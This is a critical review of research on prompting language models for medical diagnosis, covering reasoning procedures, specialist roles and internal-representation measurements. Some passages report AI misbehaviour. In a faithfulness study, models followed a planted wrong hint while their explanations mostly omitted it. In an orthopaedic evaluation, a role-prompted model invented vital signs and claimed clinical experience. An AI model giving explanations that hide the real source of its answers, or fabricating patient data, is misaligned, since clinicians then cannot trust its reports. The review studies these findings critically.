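An 80-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip. Soon afterwards she is breathless, confused and feverish, with tiny red spots called petechiae on her chest. She has a fat embolism, meaning fat from her bone marrow has entered her blood and is blocking small vessels. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used this case as a worked example in prompts for four diagnostic strategies. The last row of the table shows a fifth strategy applied to the same patient.

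| Strategy | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Petechiae, confusion, breathlessness and recent surgery together suggest fat embolism. |
| Differential diagnosis | It could be a blood clot in the lung, fat embolism, a heart attack, blood loss or a drug reaction. The petechiae favour fat embolism. |
| Analytic reasoning | Surgery disturbed the marrow. Fat in the brain's vessels explains the confusion, and fat in the lungs' vessels explains the fast pulse. |
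| Bayesian updating | Fat embolism starts at 0.05%. Petechiae raise it to 5%, confusion to 10% and bone surgery to 60%. |
| Hypothesis testing | Fat embolism is the working diagnosis and a blood clot is its best rival. Petechiae separate the two. Would a clot on a scan change the answer? |

Lavrenko traces hypothesis testing to a 1983 paper by the physician Jerome Kassirer, who described diagnosis as a cycle of proposing explanations, comparing them with the findings and revising those not ruled out.

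Bayesian updating has an exact form. The odds of a disease after a finding are

odds after = odds before × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A rise from 0.05% to 5% implies that petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with a fat embolism as in those without one. The worked example gives neither this ratio nor a source for it, so a model that copies the example will write a rising series of percentages without calculating anything. In the prompt's second example, a man has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The last step mistakenly assigns the final 55% to "myocardial infarction" before concluding that he has Dressler syndrome. If this prompt does badly, its examples may be at fault rather than Bayesian reasoning.

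### Thirty cues for GPT-3.5

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, ran the first large comparison. They tested InstructGPT, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which wrote its reasoning after a short cue such as "Let's think step by step". A second, fixed prompt then drew out the letter, which avoided many of the scoring problems described earlier. The researchers tried 30 variants on 100 MedQA questions, one of them with no cue at all, and took five cues on to the full test sets. The percentages correct were:

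| Cue (shortened) | 100 trial questions | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| Think step by step | 40 | 47.1 | 40.8 | 60.0 |
| Think step by step like a medical expert | 43 | 46.8 | 43.3 | 59.8 |
| Use inductive reasoning, given the medical question | 48 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 66.2 |
| Differentiate like a medical expert | 47 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 58.0 |
| Derive the differential diagnosis | 48 | 45.1 | 42.1 | 55.6 |

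The differential-diagnosis cue tied for first place on the trial questions but came last of the five cues on the full MedQA test. The plain cue scored eight points below it in the trial and two points above it on the full test. Liévin and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each trial score at about five points, and choosing the best three of 30 such scores tends to select cues that were lucky. On the full test, none of the medical cues did significantly better than the plain one. Two Bayesian cues scored only 33% and 31% in the trial and were not run on the full test.

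Every cue lowered accuracy on the other two test sets. On PubMedQA, the differential-diagnosis cue, which suits that test set poorly, lowered accuracy by 17.6 points. The plain cue lowered it by 13.2, so most of the drop probably came from having the model write out its reasoning at all.

These cues are so short that input length hardly matters. The researchers did not run a non-medical cue of the same form as a control on the full test sets. They tested "Think step by step like a scientist" only in the trial, where it scored 39%. They also did not control the length of the reasoning, which in the trial was about a third longer with the differential-diagnosis cue than with the plain one.

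### Diagnostic strategies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Savage and colleagues tested their strategies more fairly by using only questions that asked for a diagnosis. They removed the answer options and had physicians mark the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. Each prompt contained an instruction and the same two example cases, with reasoning written in the style of the strategy. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt had the same structure.

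| Prompt | GPT-3.5 (518 questions) | GPT-4 (498 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Pattern recognition | 48% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Analytic reasoning | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian updating | 42% | 72% |

Only two differences from ordinary chain of thought were significant: GPT-3.5 lost 8.9 points with differential diagnosis and 6.0 with analytic reasoning. GPT-4 could imitate all four strategies, but none changed its score significantly. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, differential diagnosis scored 34% and ordinary chain of thought 38%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −11.4 to +2.1 points. Both sets of results are compatible with a real gain or loss of a few points.

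The study never tested GPT-4 without chain of thought, so it has no baseline for that model. GPT-3.5 scored 31% without chain of thought and 15 points higher with it, but that gain also reflects two worked examples and a vote over several sampled answers, neither of which the baseline had. The study also lacks a control prompt that uses a non-clinical procedure with equally long examples. While developing the prompts, the researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 did better when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps.

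The answer format may affect whether a procedure helps. In *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs*, Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024) tested two prompts on two Llama 2 models. One had the model consider the answer options in turn. The other, the clinical method, had it read the case one finding at a time, adding and dropping diagnoses as a clinician might. With options, the clinical method scored slightly lower, at 40.6% against 41% for the smaller model and 50% against 52% for the larger. Without options, medical students approved of more answers under the clinical method than under a version of the other prompt adapted to open questions, at 83% against 56% for the smaller model and 87% against 84% for the larger. The students judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, so some of the gain could come from presentation. On 25 real cases supplied by doctors,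 the clinical method did slightly worse with both models.

### Organising the case first

The best-known positive result comes from radiology. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. The baseline prompt already included instructions to act as a physician and work from a differential diagnosis to the most likely answer. In the two-step version, the model first summarized the case under twelve categories, such as family history, vital signs and imaging findings, then diagnosed it using both the original text and the summary. In a third version, the model made the diagnosis from the summary alone.

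The two-step version got 195 cases right (60.6%), compared with 182 (56.5%) for the baseline and 181 (56.2%) for the summary alone. It got 27 cases right that the baseline missed, and missed 14 that the baseline got right. Sonoda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 for this difference, but the exact form of McNemar's test gives about 0.06. The evidence is stronger when a case counts as correct if any of the model's top three diagnoses is right. By that measure, the two-step version got 18 cases right that the baseline missed and missed 5 that the baseline got right, for an exact p-value of about 0.011.

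The summary-only control shows that organizing the information is not enough. But the two-step version also added a second call to the model, the role of an "experienced Diagnostic Radiologist", and a second account of the same case. The second account alone might have helped. Lavrenko cites 2025 work by Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues, who found that repeating the whole prompt made models more accurate when they were not reasoning at length. The comparison therefore lacks a control in which the model uses an extra pass to copy the case out or retell it in plain prose, without clinical structure, before diagnosing it.

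### Eight steps in eight arrangements

Lavrenko's experiment of September 2026, a single-author preprint, is the most direct test of whether carrying out a clinical procedure improves answers. The instruction asked for eight headed sections in order:

1. The facts of the case
2. What those facts imply
3. A provisional choice
4. The strongest rival to that choice
5. The finding that separates the two
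6. Evidence that would reverse the choice
7. A second look at the choice
8. The final letter

The instruction barred the model from choosing an answer before the third section. Seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 each from MedQA, MedXpertQA and AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions. The instruction appeared in the system prompt, before the question, after it, in any combination of these places, or not at all, which made eight arrangements and 16,800 planned replies. A program checked whether the model carried out all eight steps in each reply.

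| Position of the instruction | Accuracy (%) | Replies that passed all eight checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | – |
| System prompt | 60.4 | 88.8 |
| Before the question | 59.6 | 92.6 |
| After the question | 60.6 | 89.3 |
| System prompt and before | 60.3 | 91.5 |
| System prompt and after | 60.6 | 94.5 |
| Before and after | 59.7 | 93.5 |
| All three | 60.1 | 93.2 |

With one copy of the instruction, the average reply contained 7.9 of the eight sections. Accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower than without the instruction, or about 15 answers in 2,100, and no placement or combination changed accuracy significantly. Truncation doesn't explain the lack of a gain, because slightly more replies were cut off without the instruction (28 of 2,100) than with any single copy (8 to 24).

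Adding a second copy raised the share of replies that passed all eight checks from 90.2% to 93.2%, but accuracy stayed at 60.21% (3,793 correct answers out of 6,300). Each model answered each question three times with one copy and three times with two, and the number of correct answers still differed for 341 of the 2,100 pairings of model and question. Two copies did better in 170 of these and one copy in 171. The study did not rerun identical prompts or try harmless rewordings, so it is unclear how many of the 341 differences were due to the second copy.

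The extra compliance was also hard to notice when reading the replies. Lavrenko, who is not a clinician, compared 30 pairs of replies in which only the two-copy version had passed all eight checks, without knowing which was which. Lavrenko judged the two equally good in 20 pairs and the two-copy version better in the other 10. The one small drawback of the second copy was that models more often committed to an answer before the third section (2.3% of replies against 1.5%).

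The procedure is unlikely to have a large benefit, at least for these models on multiple-choice questions. If about 15% of pairs were discordant, a study with 2,100 independent pairs could reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points. The smallest difference this study could reliably detect is somewhat larger, because all seven models answered the same 300 questions and so the pairs are not fully independent. The study also had no control procedure with eight non-clinical headings, so it could have missed a small benefit from the clinical content if the rigid format cancelled it out.

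### Carrying out the steps and deciding by them

A model's reply can contain the requested reasoning steps without those steps determining its answer, just as a student can guess B and then fill in a differential diagnosis that ends in B. Savage and colleagues thought GPT-4 might be doing something similar, but they also considered that its reasoning might differ from a doctor's, or that the questions left no room for improvement.

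In Lavrenko's figures, compliance with the prescribed steps and correct answers appear only loosely linked. The number of fully compliant replies changed between one copy and two in 480 of the 2,100 pairings, and the number of correct answers also changed in 101 of these (21%). Where compliance stayed the same, the number of correct answers changed in 15% of pairings. The small difference could arise because the steps matter a little, or because replies to some questions are less stable in every respect.

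A more direct test is to change the facts in a question and see whether the reasoning changes. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions they had edited by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant words in the reasoning.

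That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so keeping it was usually reasonable, and good reasoning need not mention a detail that makes no difference. Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, then had the model continue, and accuracy hardly changed. The models still had the question, so they may have worked out the answer again, but if so they were not relying on the reasoning they had been given. Most of the 14 models are small.

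In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested larger models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 MedQA questions. For each reasoning step, they blacked out the part of the question that the step had relied on, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the stated reasoning didn't produce the answers, because exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

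Their test with hints is more convincing. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these explanations, and the other two models almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would have seen only a medical argument for an answer the model had taken from it.

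### Models that already reason

A prompt that asks for reasoning may add little to newer models, which reason unprompted. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, had models search surgical patients' records for 22 complications. In one version, the model had to write its diagnostic reasoning before each conclusion. This significantly improved the performance of several general models, but the gains for models trained to reason were marginal and not significant.

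The other results are similar or slightly worse. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on inferences about clinical trials, using only 40 main items. Step-by-step prompts changed accuracy by −0.5 points for o3, zero for Gemini 2.5 and +5.0 for DeepSeek R1. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models, and weaker models lost more. DeepSeek R1 lost 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6.

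Wu and colleagues' tasks included extracting terms and coding documents, where there is often little to reason about and the answer must fit a strict format. Some of the loss may therefore come from unreadable answers, which may also have contributed to the 5.7-point loss for MedGemma's smaller version under chain of thought. On the same items, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning and shrank when the reasoning kept to medical concepts in the text.

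All three studies tested general requests for reasoning, which specify less clinical method than Savage's or Lavrenko's prompts. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* reports a conflicting result from more elaborate instructions. It found that prompts asking the model to examine its own thinking, or to put safety first, gave the highest diagnostic accuracy scores with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and o3, with a mean difference of 8.4 points. Asking the model to examine its own thinking also raised ethical reasoning scores from 68.1% to 76.8%. Graders can reward a model for writing out considerations it would otherwise have omitted, but this less obviously explains better diagnoses, and the experiment is worth repeating with a length-matched control.

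Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, examined how a prescribed procedure changes the reasoning of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One prompt told the model to summarise the problem, challenge each diagnosis, and then defend or revise it. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, converted all the replies into diagrams of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. The procedure increased visible analysis of what separates one diagnosis from another by 33%. Doctors are thought to reason in similar ways about similar cases, but the procedure did not make a model do this more.

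Patel also found that two models' diagrams were about as similar when both models were wrong (0.484) as when both were right (0.488). However, nearly all of the similarity score comes from the diagrams' general shape and very little from their medical content, so the score could hardly have detected better clinical reasoning.

For models trained to reason, the evidence gives little support for adding a request to reason, and there is too little evidence to tell whether a detailed clinical procedure helps. In Kassis's test, which is the best controlled, long professional profiles that included procedures did not improve Gemini 3.8 Flash's medical answers. None of the tests in this section includes a GPT-6 model.

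### Procedures that work as checklists

The strongest evidence for a clinical procedure comes from a task with many answers instead of one. In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for mistakes in 1,200 radiology reports, 900 of which contained errors that a hospital had recorded. The procedure was to check six things in order: anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between the findings and the conclusion, completeness, and terminology. The researchers fixed these steps before the test.

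They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall R (the share of real errors that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Mean F1 was 0.77 when the prompt simply asked for a list of errors and 0.85 when it prescribed the radiology procedure. For two models, the researchers also tested a general instruction to reason step by step, a control that many other studies lack. GPT-4o scored 0.88 with the simple request, 0.898 with the general instruction and 0.930 with the radiology procedure, so nearly two-thirds of its gain came from the specific steps. Llama 3.3 scored 0.857 with the general instruction and 0.892 with the procedure.

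The specific steps organise the reasoning and also tell the model where errors tend to be. A model asked only to list errors might not count a missing follow-up recommendation as one. The scoring also required the model to put each error in the right category, and several of the steps closely match those categories. A control prompt could test the effect of this information by listing the same six kinds of error without asking the model to check them in order. None of the seven models was trained to reason at length before answering, so the result may not hold for models that were.

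Gao and colleagues similarly found that a small model's F1 rose by 0.256 when it assessed one surgical complication at a time instead of all 22 together. In another study of clinical-trial inferences, *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), prompts with built-in reasoning steps raised F1 by up to 14 points over the best prompt without examples, although no single strategy was best for every type of reasoning. Such prompts may help most when a model would otherwise overlook part of the task, which is less likely on an exam question with four options.

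### Reading the steps to check the answer

Supporters of procedure prompts can reply that accuracy is the wrong test because, even if a model is right equally often with and without a procedure, a doctor might still prefer an answer with a differential diagnosis, where a visible mistake suggests that the answer may be wrong. Savage and colleagues make this argument and offer some evidence. Two physicians read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis explanations without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false or illogical statements in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones.

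These rates make a flawed explanation a useful warning. If GPT-4 gets 78 of 100 cases right, as it did on the full set, a reader would find flaws in the explanations for about 14 of the 22 wrong answers and 14 of the 78 right ones. About half of the answers with flawed explanations would therefore be wrong, compared with about 11% of those with sound-looking explanations.

The link between faulty reasoning and wrong answers does not seem to depend on a clinical procedure, though. In 2022, a medical expert read 50 explanations that Liévin and colleagues produced with their five cues, including the plain one. The expert found a faulty reasoning step in 29 of the 34 explanations that led to wrong answers and in 2 of the 16 that led to right ones. Neither study tested whether a prescribed procedure makes errors easier to spot than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

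How well a model appears to reason is also a limited guide to whether to trust it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) scored the visible reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), but GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.9 and its accuracy, 56.4%, was below the median.

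Li and colleagues argue that the written steps can be useful even though they may not show how the model reached its answer. Their system displays each reported error beside the sentence it refers to, so a radiologist can check the claim against the report. This works when the evidence is in the report, but less well for a claim such as "petechiae make a blood clot unlikely", which a reader has to check against medical knowledge. The hint experiment also shows that a model can write a medical argument for a wrong answer without revealing where the answer came from. Reading the steps takes time too, and the radiology procedure made the models 68% slower. A trial could measure the benefit by giving doctors the same model answers with a clinical procedure, with ordinary reasoning or with no explanation, and counting how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject.

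## Specialist roles and whether they fit the case

A specialist role in a prompt can provide information about the case. Hospitals do not send patients to cardiologists at random, so "You are a cardiologist" before a note about breathlessness is some evidence that the cause is in the heart rather than the lungs. "You are a doctor" adds almost no information if the prompt already includes the patient's symptoms and blood pressure. An experiment that finds a benefit from a specialist role therefore has to separate the effect of this added information from the effect of asking the model to act as a specialist.

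The assigned specialist may also be wrong for the case. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a study of systems in which several models play different specialists, counts two kinds of mismatch. The specialist may treat unrelated conditions, like an orthopaedist asked about a viral fever, or may be unqualified to read the data, like a psychiatrist given a tissue slide. In the experiments described earlier, Kassis's mismatched profiles lowered accuracy only slightly, while one model in the Wharton tests often refused questions outside its assigned field.

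### Seventeen chapters and six conditions

The most detailed test of fit is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, from October 2026. It used discharge notes, which hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. Professional coders had labelled each stay with codes from ICD-9-CM, the American version of an international list of diseases. The researchers sorted 8,617 notes by their main code into 17 broad chapters, such as cancers, mental disorders and diseases of the circulatory system. The model read a note and answered with a letter from A to Q for the chapter of the principal diagnosis.

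Each note appeared under six conditions: a specialty that matched the case (such as cardiology for a heart attack), a specialty that conflicted with it, a specialty drawn at random, a general physician, a role outside medicine, and no role.

### Measuring a direction inside the model

The researchers also measured whether a role changed the model's internal representation of the patient. They averaged the model's hidden states over all the tokens in a note. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then rewrote this average as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. For the circulatory chapter, the researchers averaged the features over circulatory notes and subtracted the average over all other notes. Translated back into the model's own numbers, the difference gives a direction, v, that is typical of circulatory disease. For any text with hidden state h, the measure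 is

projection = h · v / ‖v‖

where h · v multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. With two numbers instead of thousands, v might be (3, 4), which has length 5. A text at (2, 1) then has a projection of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. If adding a role moves it to (3, 1), the projection rises to 2.6, so the role has pushed the model's state towards that chapter.

A direction can distinguish notes without affecting the answer, so the researchers also added each direction to the hidden state while the model was choosing its letter. In four Qwen models, adding the directions raised the average probability of the correct letter by 4.1 to 6.9 percentage points, more than random directions of the same strength did. In the six Gemma models, the rise was at most 1.9 points, and the interval included zero for two of them.

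### Gains from the matched specialty

Matched roles raised accuracy over no role in all ten models compared. (An eleventh gave the same letter for about 98% of notes.) The gains are all multiples of 1/340, which suggests 340 test notes, 20 from each chapter. On that assumption, the reported gains and p-values imply how many answers the role corrected and how many it spoiled:

| Model | Gain (points) | Corrected | Spoiled | Internal shift (t) |
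|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5.9 | 24 | 4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 4.1 | 17 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.8 | 13 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 2.9 | 19 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 7.6 | 28 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8.2 | 29 | 1 | 2.9 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 7.4 | 26 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 11.2 | 40 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 4.7 | 17 | 1 | 5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 5.9 | 20 | 0 | 6.8 |

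Every gain is statistically significant except that of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (p = 0.087). Compared with no role, the wrong specialty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points (one note in 340) in the Qwen models and by at most about two points in the instruction-tuned Gemma models. These figures exclude the two Gemma models without instruction tuning (marked "pt"), one of which had the largest gain.

The last column compares the projection onto the true chapter under the matched and wrong specialties. A larger t means a more consistent shift. The table gives little support for the researchers' conclusion that the right role works by moving the model along the chapter's direction. The shift was most consistent in the Qwen models, which mostly gained less, and weakest in the three Gemma models that gained most. The t values may also be inflated, because the appendix says the researchers measured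 the projection at the layer where roles had the largest effect. The main text says they used the layer where adding the direction had worked best.

They examined one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, in more detail. A random specialty barely changed the model's projection onto the true chapter (−0.08, p = 0.83), while the matched specialty raised it 1.30 more than the random one did. By subtraction, the general physician role produced about 40% of the matched role's shift, although the difference between those two roles was uncertain (p = 0.054). The matched specialty's effect is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding of no separate pathways for different doctor roles, because their roles differed mostly in seniority and nationality rather than in the organ treated.

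### A role chosen from the answer key

The researchers chose the matched role based on the label the model had to predict. A program could therefore ignore the note, translate "cardiologist" into "circulatory system", and score close to 100%. Given the wrong specialty, it would score zero. The models did neither, so they must have relied mostly on the note, which is why the researchers call them "internally coherent".

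But a model could rely mostly on the note and still use the role as a clue when the top answers are close. Suppose it gives respiratory disease 45%, circulatory disease 40% and each of the other 15 chapters 1%, the right answer is circulatory, and a role doubles the weight of its own chapter. "You are a cardiologist" raises the weight of circulatory disease from 40 to 80, above the 45 for respiratory disease, so the model now answers correctly. "You are a dermatologist" only raises skin disease from 1 to 2, so the model still answers respiratory disease.

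If the two leading chapters are swapped, the model is narrowly right without a role, and only a lung specialist's role, one of 16 possible wrong specialties, would spoil the answer. If narrow misses and narrow successes are equally common, a wrong role picked at random should spoil about one answer for every 16 that the matched role corrects. The matched role corrected between 13 and 24 answers in the Qwen models, so a wrong role should make each model get about one more note wrong, which is roughly what happened. The small harm from wrong roles is therefore good evidence that models don't follow a role blindly, but poor evidence that the matched role does more than give a hint.

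The notes also included the doctor's discharge diagnosis, so the task required little diagnosis. The harder part was probably deciding which diagnosis was the principal one. A patient may leave hospital with heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes, which belong to three different chapters. The model can guess from the word "cardiologist" that the coder put heart failure first, and so score better without understanding the patient any better.

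The internal shift can't settle the question either. In four of the Qwen models, a chapter's title alone activated 1.3 to 2.9 of the ten features most typical of that chapter. The word "cardiologist" might likewise raise the circulatory measure even if the prompt describes no patient.

A simple control would give the model the role, the question and the 17 options, but no note. If "You are a cardiologist" makes it choose the circulatory chapter nearly every time, the role carries the answer by itself. The same prompt would show how much of the internal shift occurs without a patient. Other controls could test the remaining possibilities:

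- Assign the specialty of the chapter that the model ranks second without a role. If roles act as clues, this near miss should do much more damage than a random wrong specialty.
- Replace the role with a fact, such as "This patient was on the cardiology ward." If accuracy rises by as much, the professional identity adds nothing.
- Ask a question that the specialty does not answer, such as whether a patient has a heart attack or a torn aorta. Both belong to the circulatory chapter.

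### Chapter names beside the wrong codes

The experiment may have a further problem. The US public health agency's page on the list, CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-9-CM)*, gives the number of chapters as 17. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* also has 17, but they are not the same ones. ICD-9-CM puts the nervous system and sense organs in a single chapter, with codes 320 to 389. The paper's appendix makes sense organs a separate chapter, and from there on almost every name sits beside the codes of the next one:

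| Letter | Name in the appendix | Codes beside it | What those codes cover in ICD-9-CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Sense organs | 390–459 | Circulatory diseases |
| H | Circulatory system | 460–519 | Respiratory diseases |
| I | Respiratory system | 520–579 | Digestive diseases |
| N | Musculoskeletal system | 740–759 | Congenital anomalies |
| Q | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 800–999 | Injury and poisoning |

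The list gives the wrong name for each of the 11 codes from G to Q. It has no injury chapter, although the paper refers to one elsewhere, and its counts add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617.

If the researchers sorted the notes by these codes and chose the roles by the names, the matched role would suit the answer key but not the patient in 11 of the 17 chapters. A heart attack, which has code 410, would be labeled "sense organs" and might be matched with an eye specialist. A patient with pneumonia would get a cardiologist. Each Qwen model showed gains in 15 or 16 chapters, so at least nine of the misnamed chapters would have shown one. A role that doesn't fit the patient could hardly raise accuracy except by revealing the expected letter.

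The researchers seem to have sorted the notes correctly. Only 89 notes are listed under sense organs. If that chapter had contained codes 390 to 459, which cover heart attacks, heart failure and strokes, it would have reached the limit of 1,000 notes per chapter, because these conditions are common in hospitals. Qwen3.5-27B also gave the correct letter an average probability of 58% without any role. If the labels had been shifted, a model that went by the chapter names would have struggled to do so well, because only about 40% of the listed notes belong to the six chapters with the right codes.

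The prompt printed in the appendix has the wrong codes next to the names. A heart attack, for example, belongs under H by name but under G by code. A cardiologist role would steer the model towards the name, so some of the gain could come from clearing up confusion the prompt created. Repeating the test without the codes would remove this possibility.

### Orthopaedic questions with open answers

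The same study tested roles on questions where the specialty was not the answer. Qwen3.5-27B replied to orthopaedic conversations from HealthBench with no role, a matched role or a conflicting one. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the replies in pairs without knowing which was which. The researchers dropped three of the 41 cases because they required literature that the model could not look up, which left 38. Ties aside, the preferences were:

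| Comparison | Both raters | Resident | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role against matched role | 41–23 | 19–13 | 22–10 |
| No role against conflicting role | 50–20 | 25–10 | 25–10 |
| Matched role against conflicting role | 36–24 | 17–15 | 19–9 |

The p-value for the 41 to 23 split is 0.033, but it was calculated as if the two raters' verdicts on the same case were independent. In the 18 cases where both raters preferred the same reply, they chose the one without a role 13 times and the one with the matched role 5 times (p = 0.096). The matched role may therefore have made the replies worse, and a large improvement is unlikely.

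The raters' comments suggest why. When asked to draft a progress note, the model in its matched role invented a blood pressure, pulse and temperature that were not in the conversation. In a conflicting role, it claimed decades of experience as a haematologist and overemphasised cancer and blood disease in a patient with back pain. Both roles also made it more likely to commit to a diagnosis or treatment when the case gave too little information.

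On the chapter task, the matched role had apparently corrected 13 of this model's answers without making any correct ones wrong. We would expect this contrast if the role mainly supplied a clue, since an orthopaedic question is obviously orthopaedic and naming the specialty doesn't answer it. But a one-letter reply also leaves no room to invent a blood pressure, so the format could explain part of the difference. In this comparison, the reply with the stronger musculoskeletal signal was preferred 48.4% of the time, so the internal measure predicted preferences no better than chance. Across all three comparisons, however, it predicted 76% of preferences in the quarter of pairs where the signals differed most.

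### An expert in epilepsy

A specialist role helped on an epilepsy task where the role could not directly reveal the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,269 descriptions of seizure symptoms and asked which of seven brain regions the seizures began in. Lip-smacking, for example, suggests the temporal lobe. The correct answer was the region whose surgical removal had stopped the patient's seizures. The model assigned each region a percentage, and the region with the highest percentage counted as its answer.

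One paper's prompts told GPT-4 or Mixtral that it was an AI assistant, a medical assistant, a neurologist or an expert epileptologist. The metric was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each region, giving more weight to regions that are more often the correct answer. Compared with the AI assistant role, the expert epileptologist role raised GPT-4's performance by 13.68% and its confidence by 9%, and Mixtral's performance by 4.47% and its confidence by 8%. The paper's introduction gives the average gain from expert roles as 13.8%, but these two performance gains average 9.1%.

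These are gains in percentage points. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *SemioLLM*, an earlier version of the study, list results for each role, although they call the third one a neuroscientist:

| GPT-4's role | Weighted F1 (%) | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 38.42 | 0.33 |
| Medical assistant | 38.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroscientist | 39.48 | 0.32 |
| Epilepsy expert | about 52.1 | 0.42 |

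The last F1 score, 52.10%, is 38.42% plus 13.68 percentage points. Reading the gain as percentage points fits the study's main test, where GPT-4 scored 52.27% with a standard prompt that also used the expert role. A relative gain of 13.68% would have brought the score only to 43.7%. The 13.68-point gain is a relative increase of about 36%.

The paper describes performance as improving with increasing specialisation, but nearly all of GPT-4's gain came with the last role. That role was also the only one described as an expert, so the gain could come from the word "expert" rather than the specialty. Adding "You are an expert cardiologist" to the test would help separate the two.

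The low starting point matters too. A program that always named the most common region would score 38.21%, so GPT-4 did barely better than that in its first three roles. If that region is the right answer for a share p of the descriptions, the program's weighted F1 is

F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

A score of 38.21% implies that p is about 54%, so such a program would be right more than half the time despite its low F1. GPT-4's rise to 52% shows that it had begun to distinguish the regions, but we can't tell from that rise how many more answers it got right.

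Scoring rules could account for some of the rise. The researchers counted missing or unreadable percentages as zero, and according to the earlier version of the paper, their program broke ties by choosing the first region listed. The paper's list starts with the temporal lobe, where such seizures most often begin. If GPT-4 gave no estimates when prompted as an AI assistant, the program may have recorded "temporal lobe" each time. Counting the zeros and ties under each role would show whether the expert role improved GPT-4's judgement or only made it give numbers more often.

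A real benefit is also plausible. About half of the descriptions are only one or two words long, so the role may provide context that a full exam question would already contain. But the models date from 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The study calculated confidence from how concentrated the percentages were:

confidence = 1 − H / log₂ 7, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share given to region i. An even split over all seven regions has a confidence of 0, and 100% for a single region has a confidence of 1. A reply of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% has a confidence of 0.44, whether or not the favoured region is correct. With good calibration, regions given 60% would be correct about 60% of the time. Dani and colleagues report calibration for different prompting methods but not for different roles, so it is unclear whether the higher confidence was justified.

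### The department or the diagnosis

In practice, nobody has the final diagnosis code when a patient arrives, so a hospital can't use it to choose the role. The hospital could instead base the role on the department where the patient is being seen, or have a model infer the specialty from the case.

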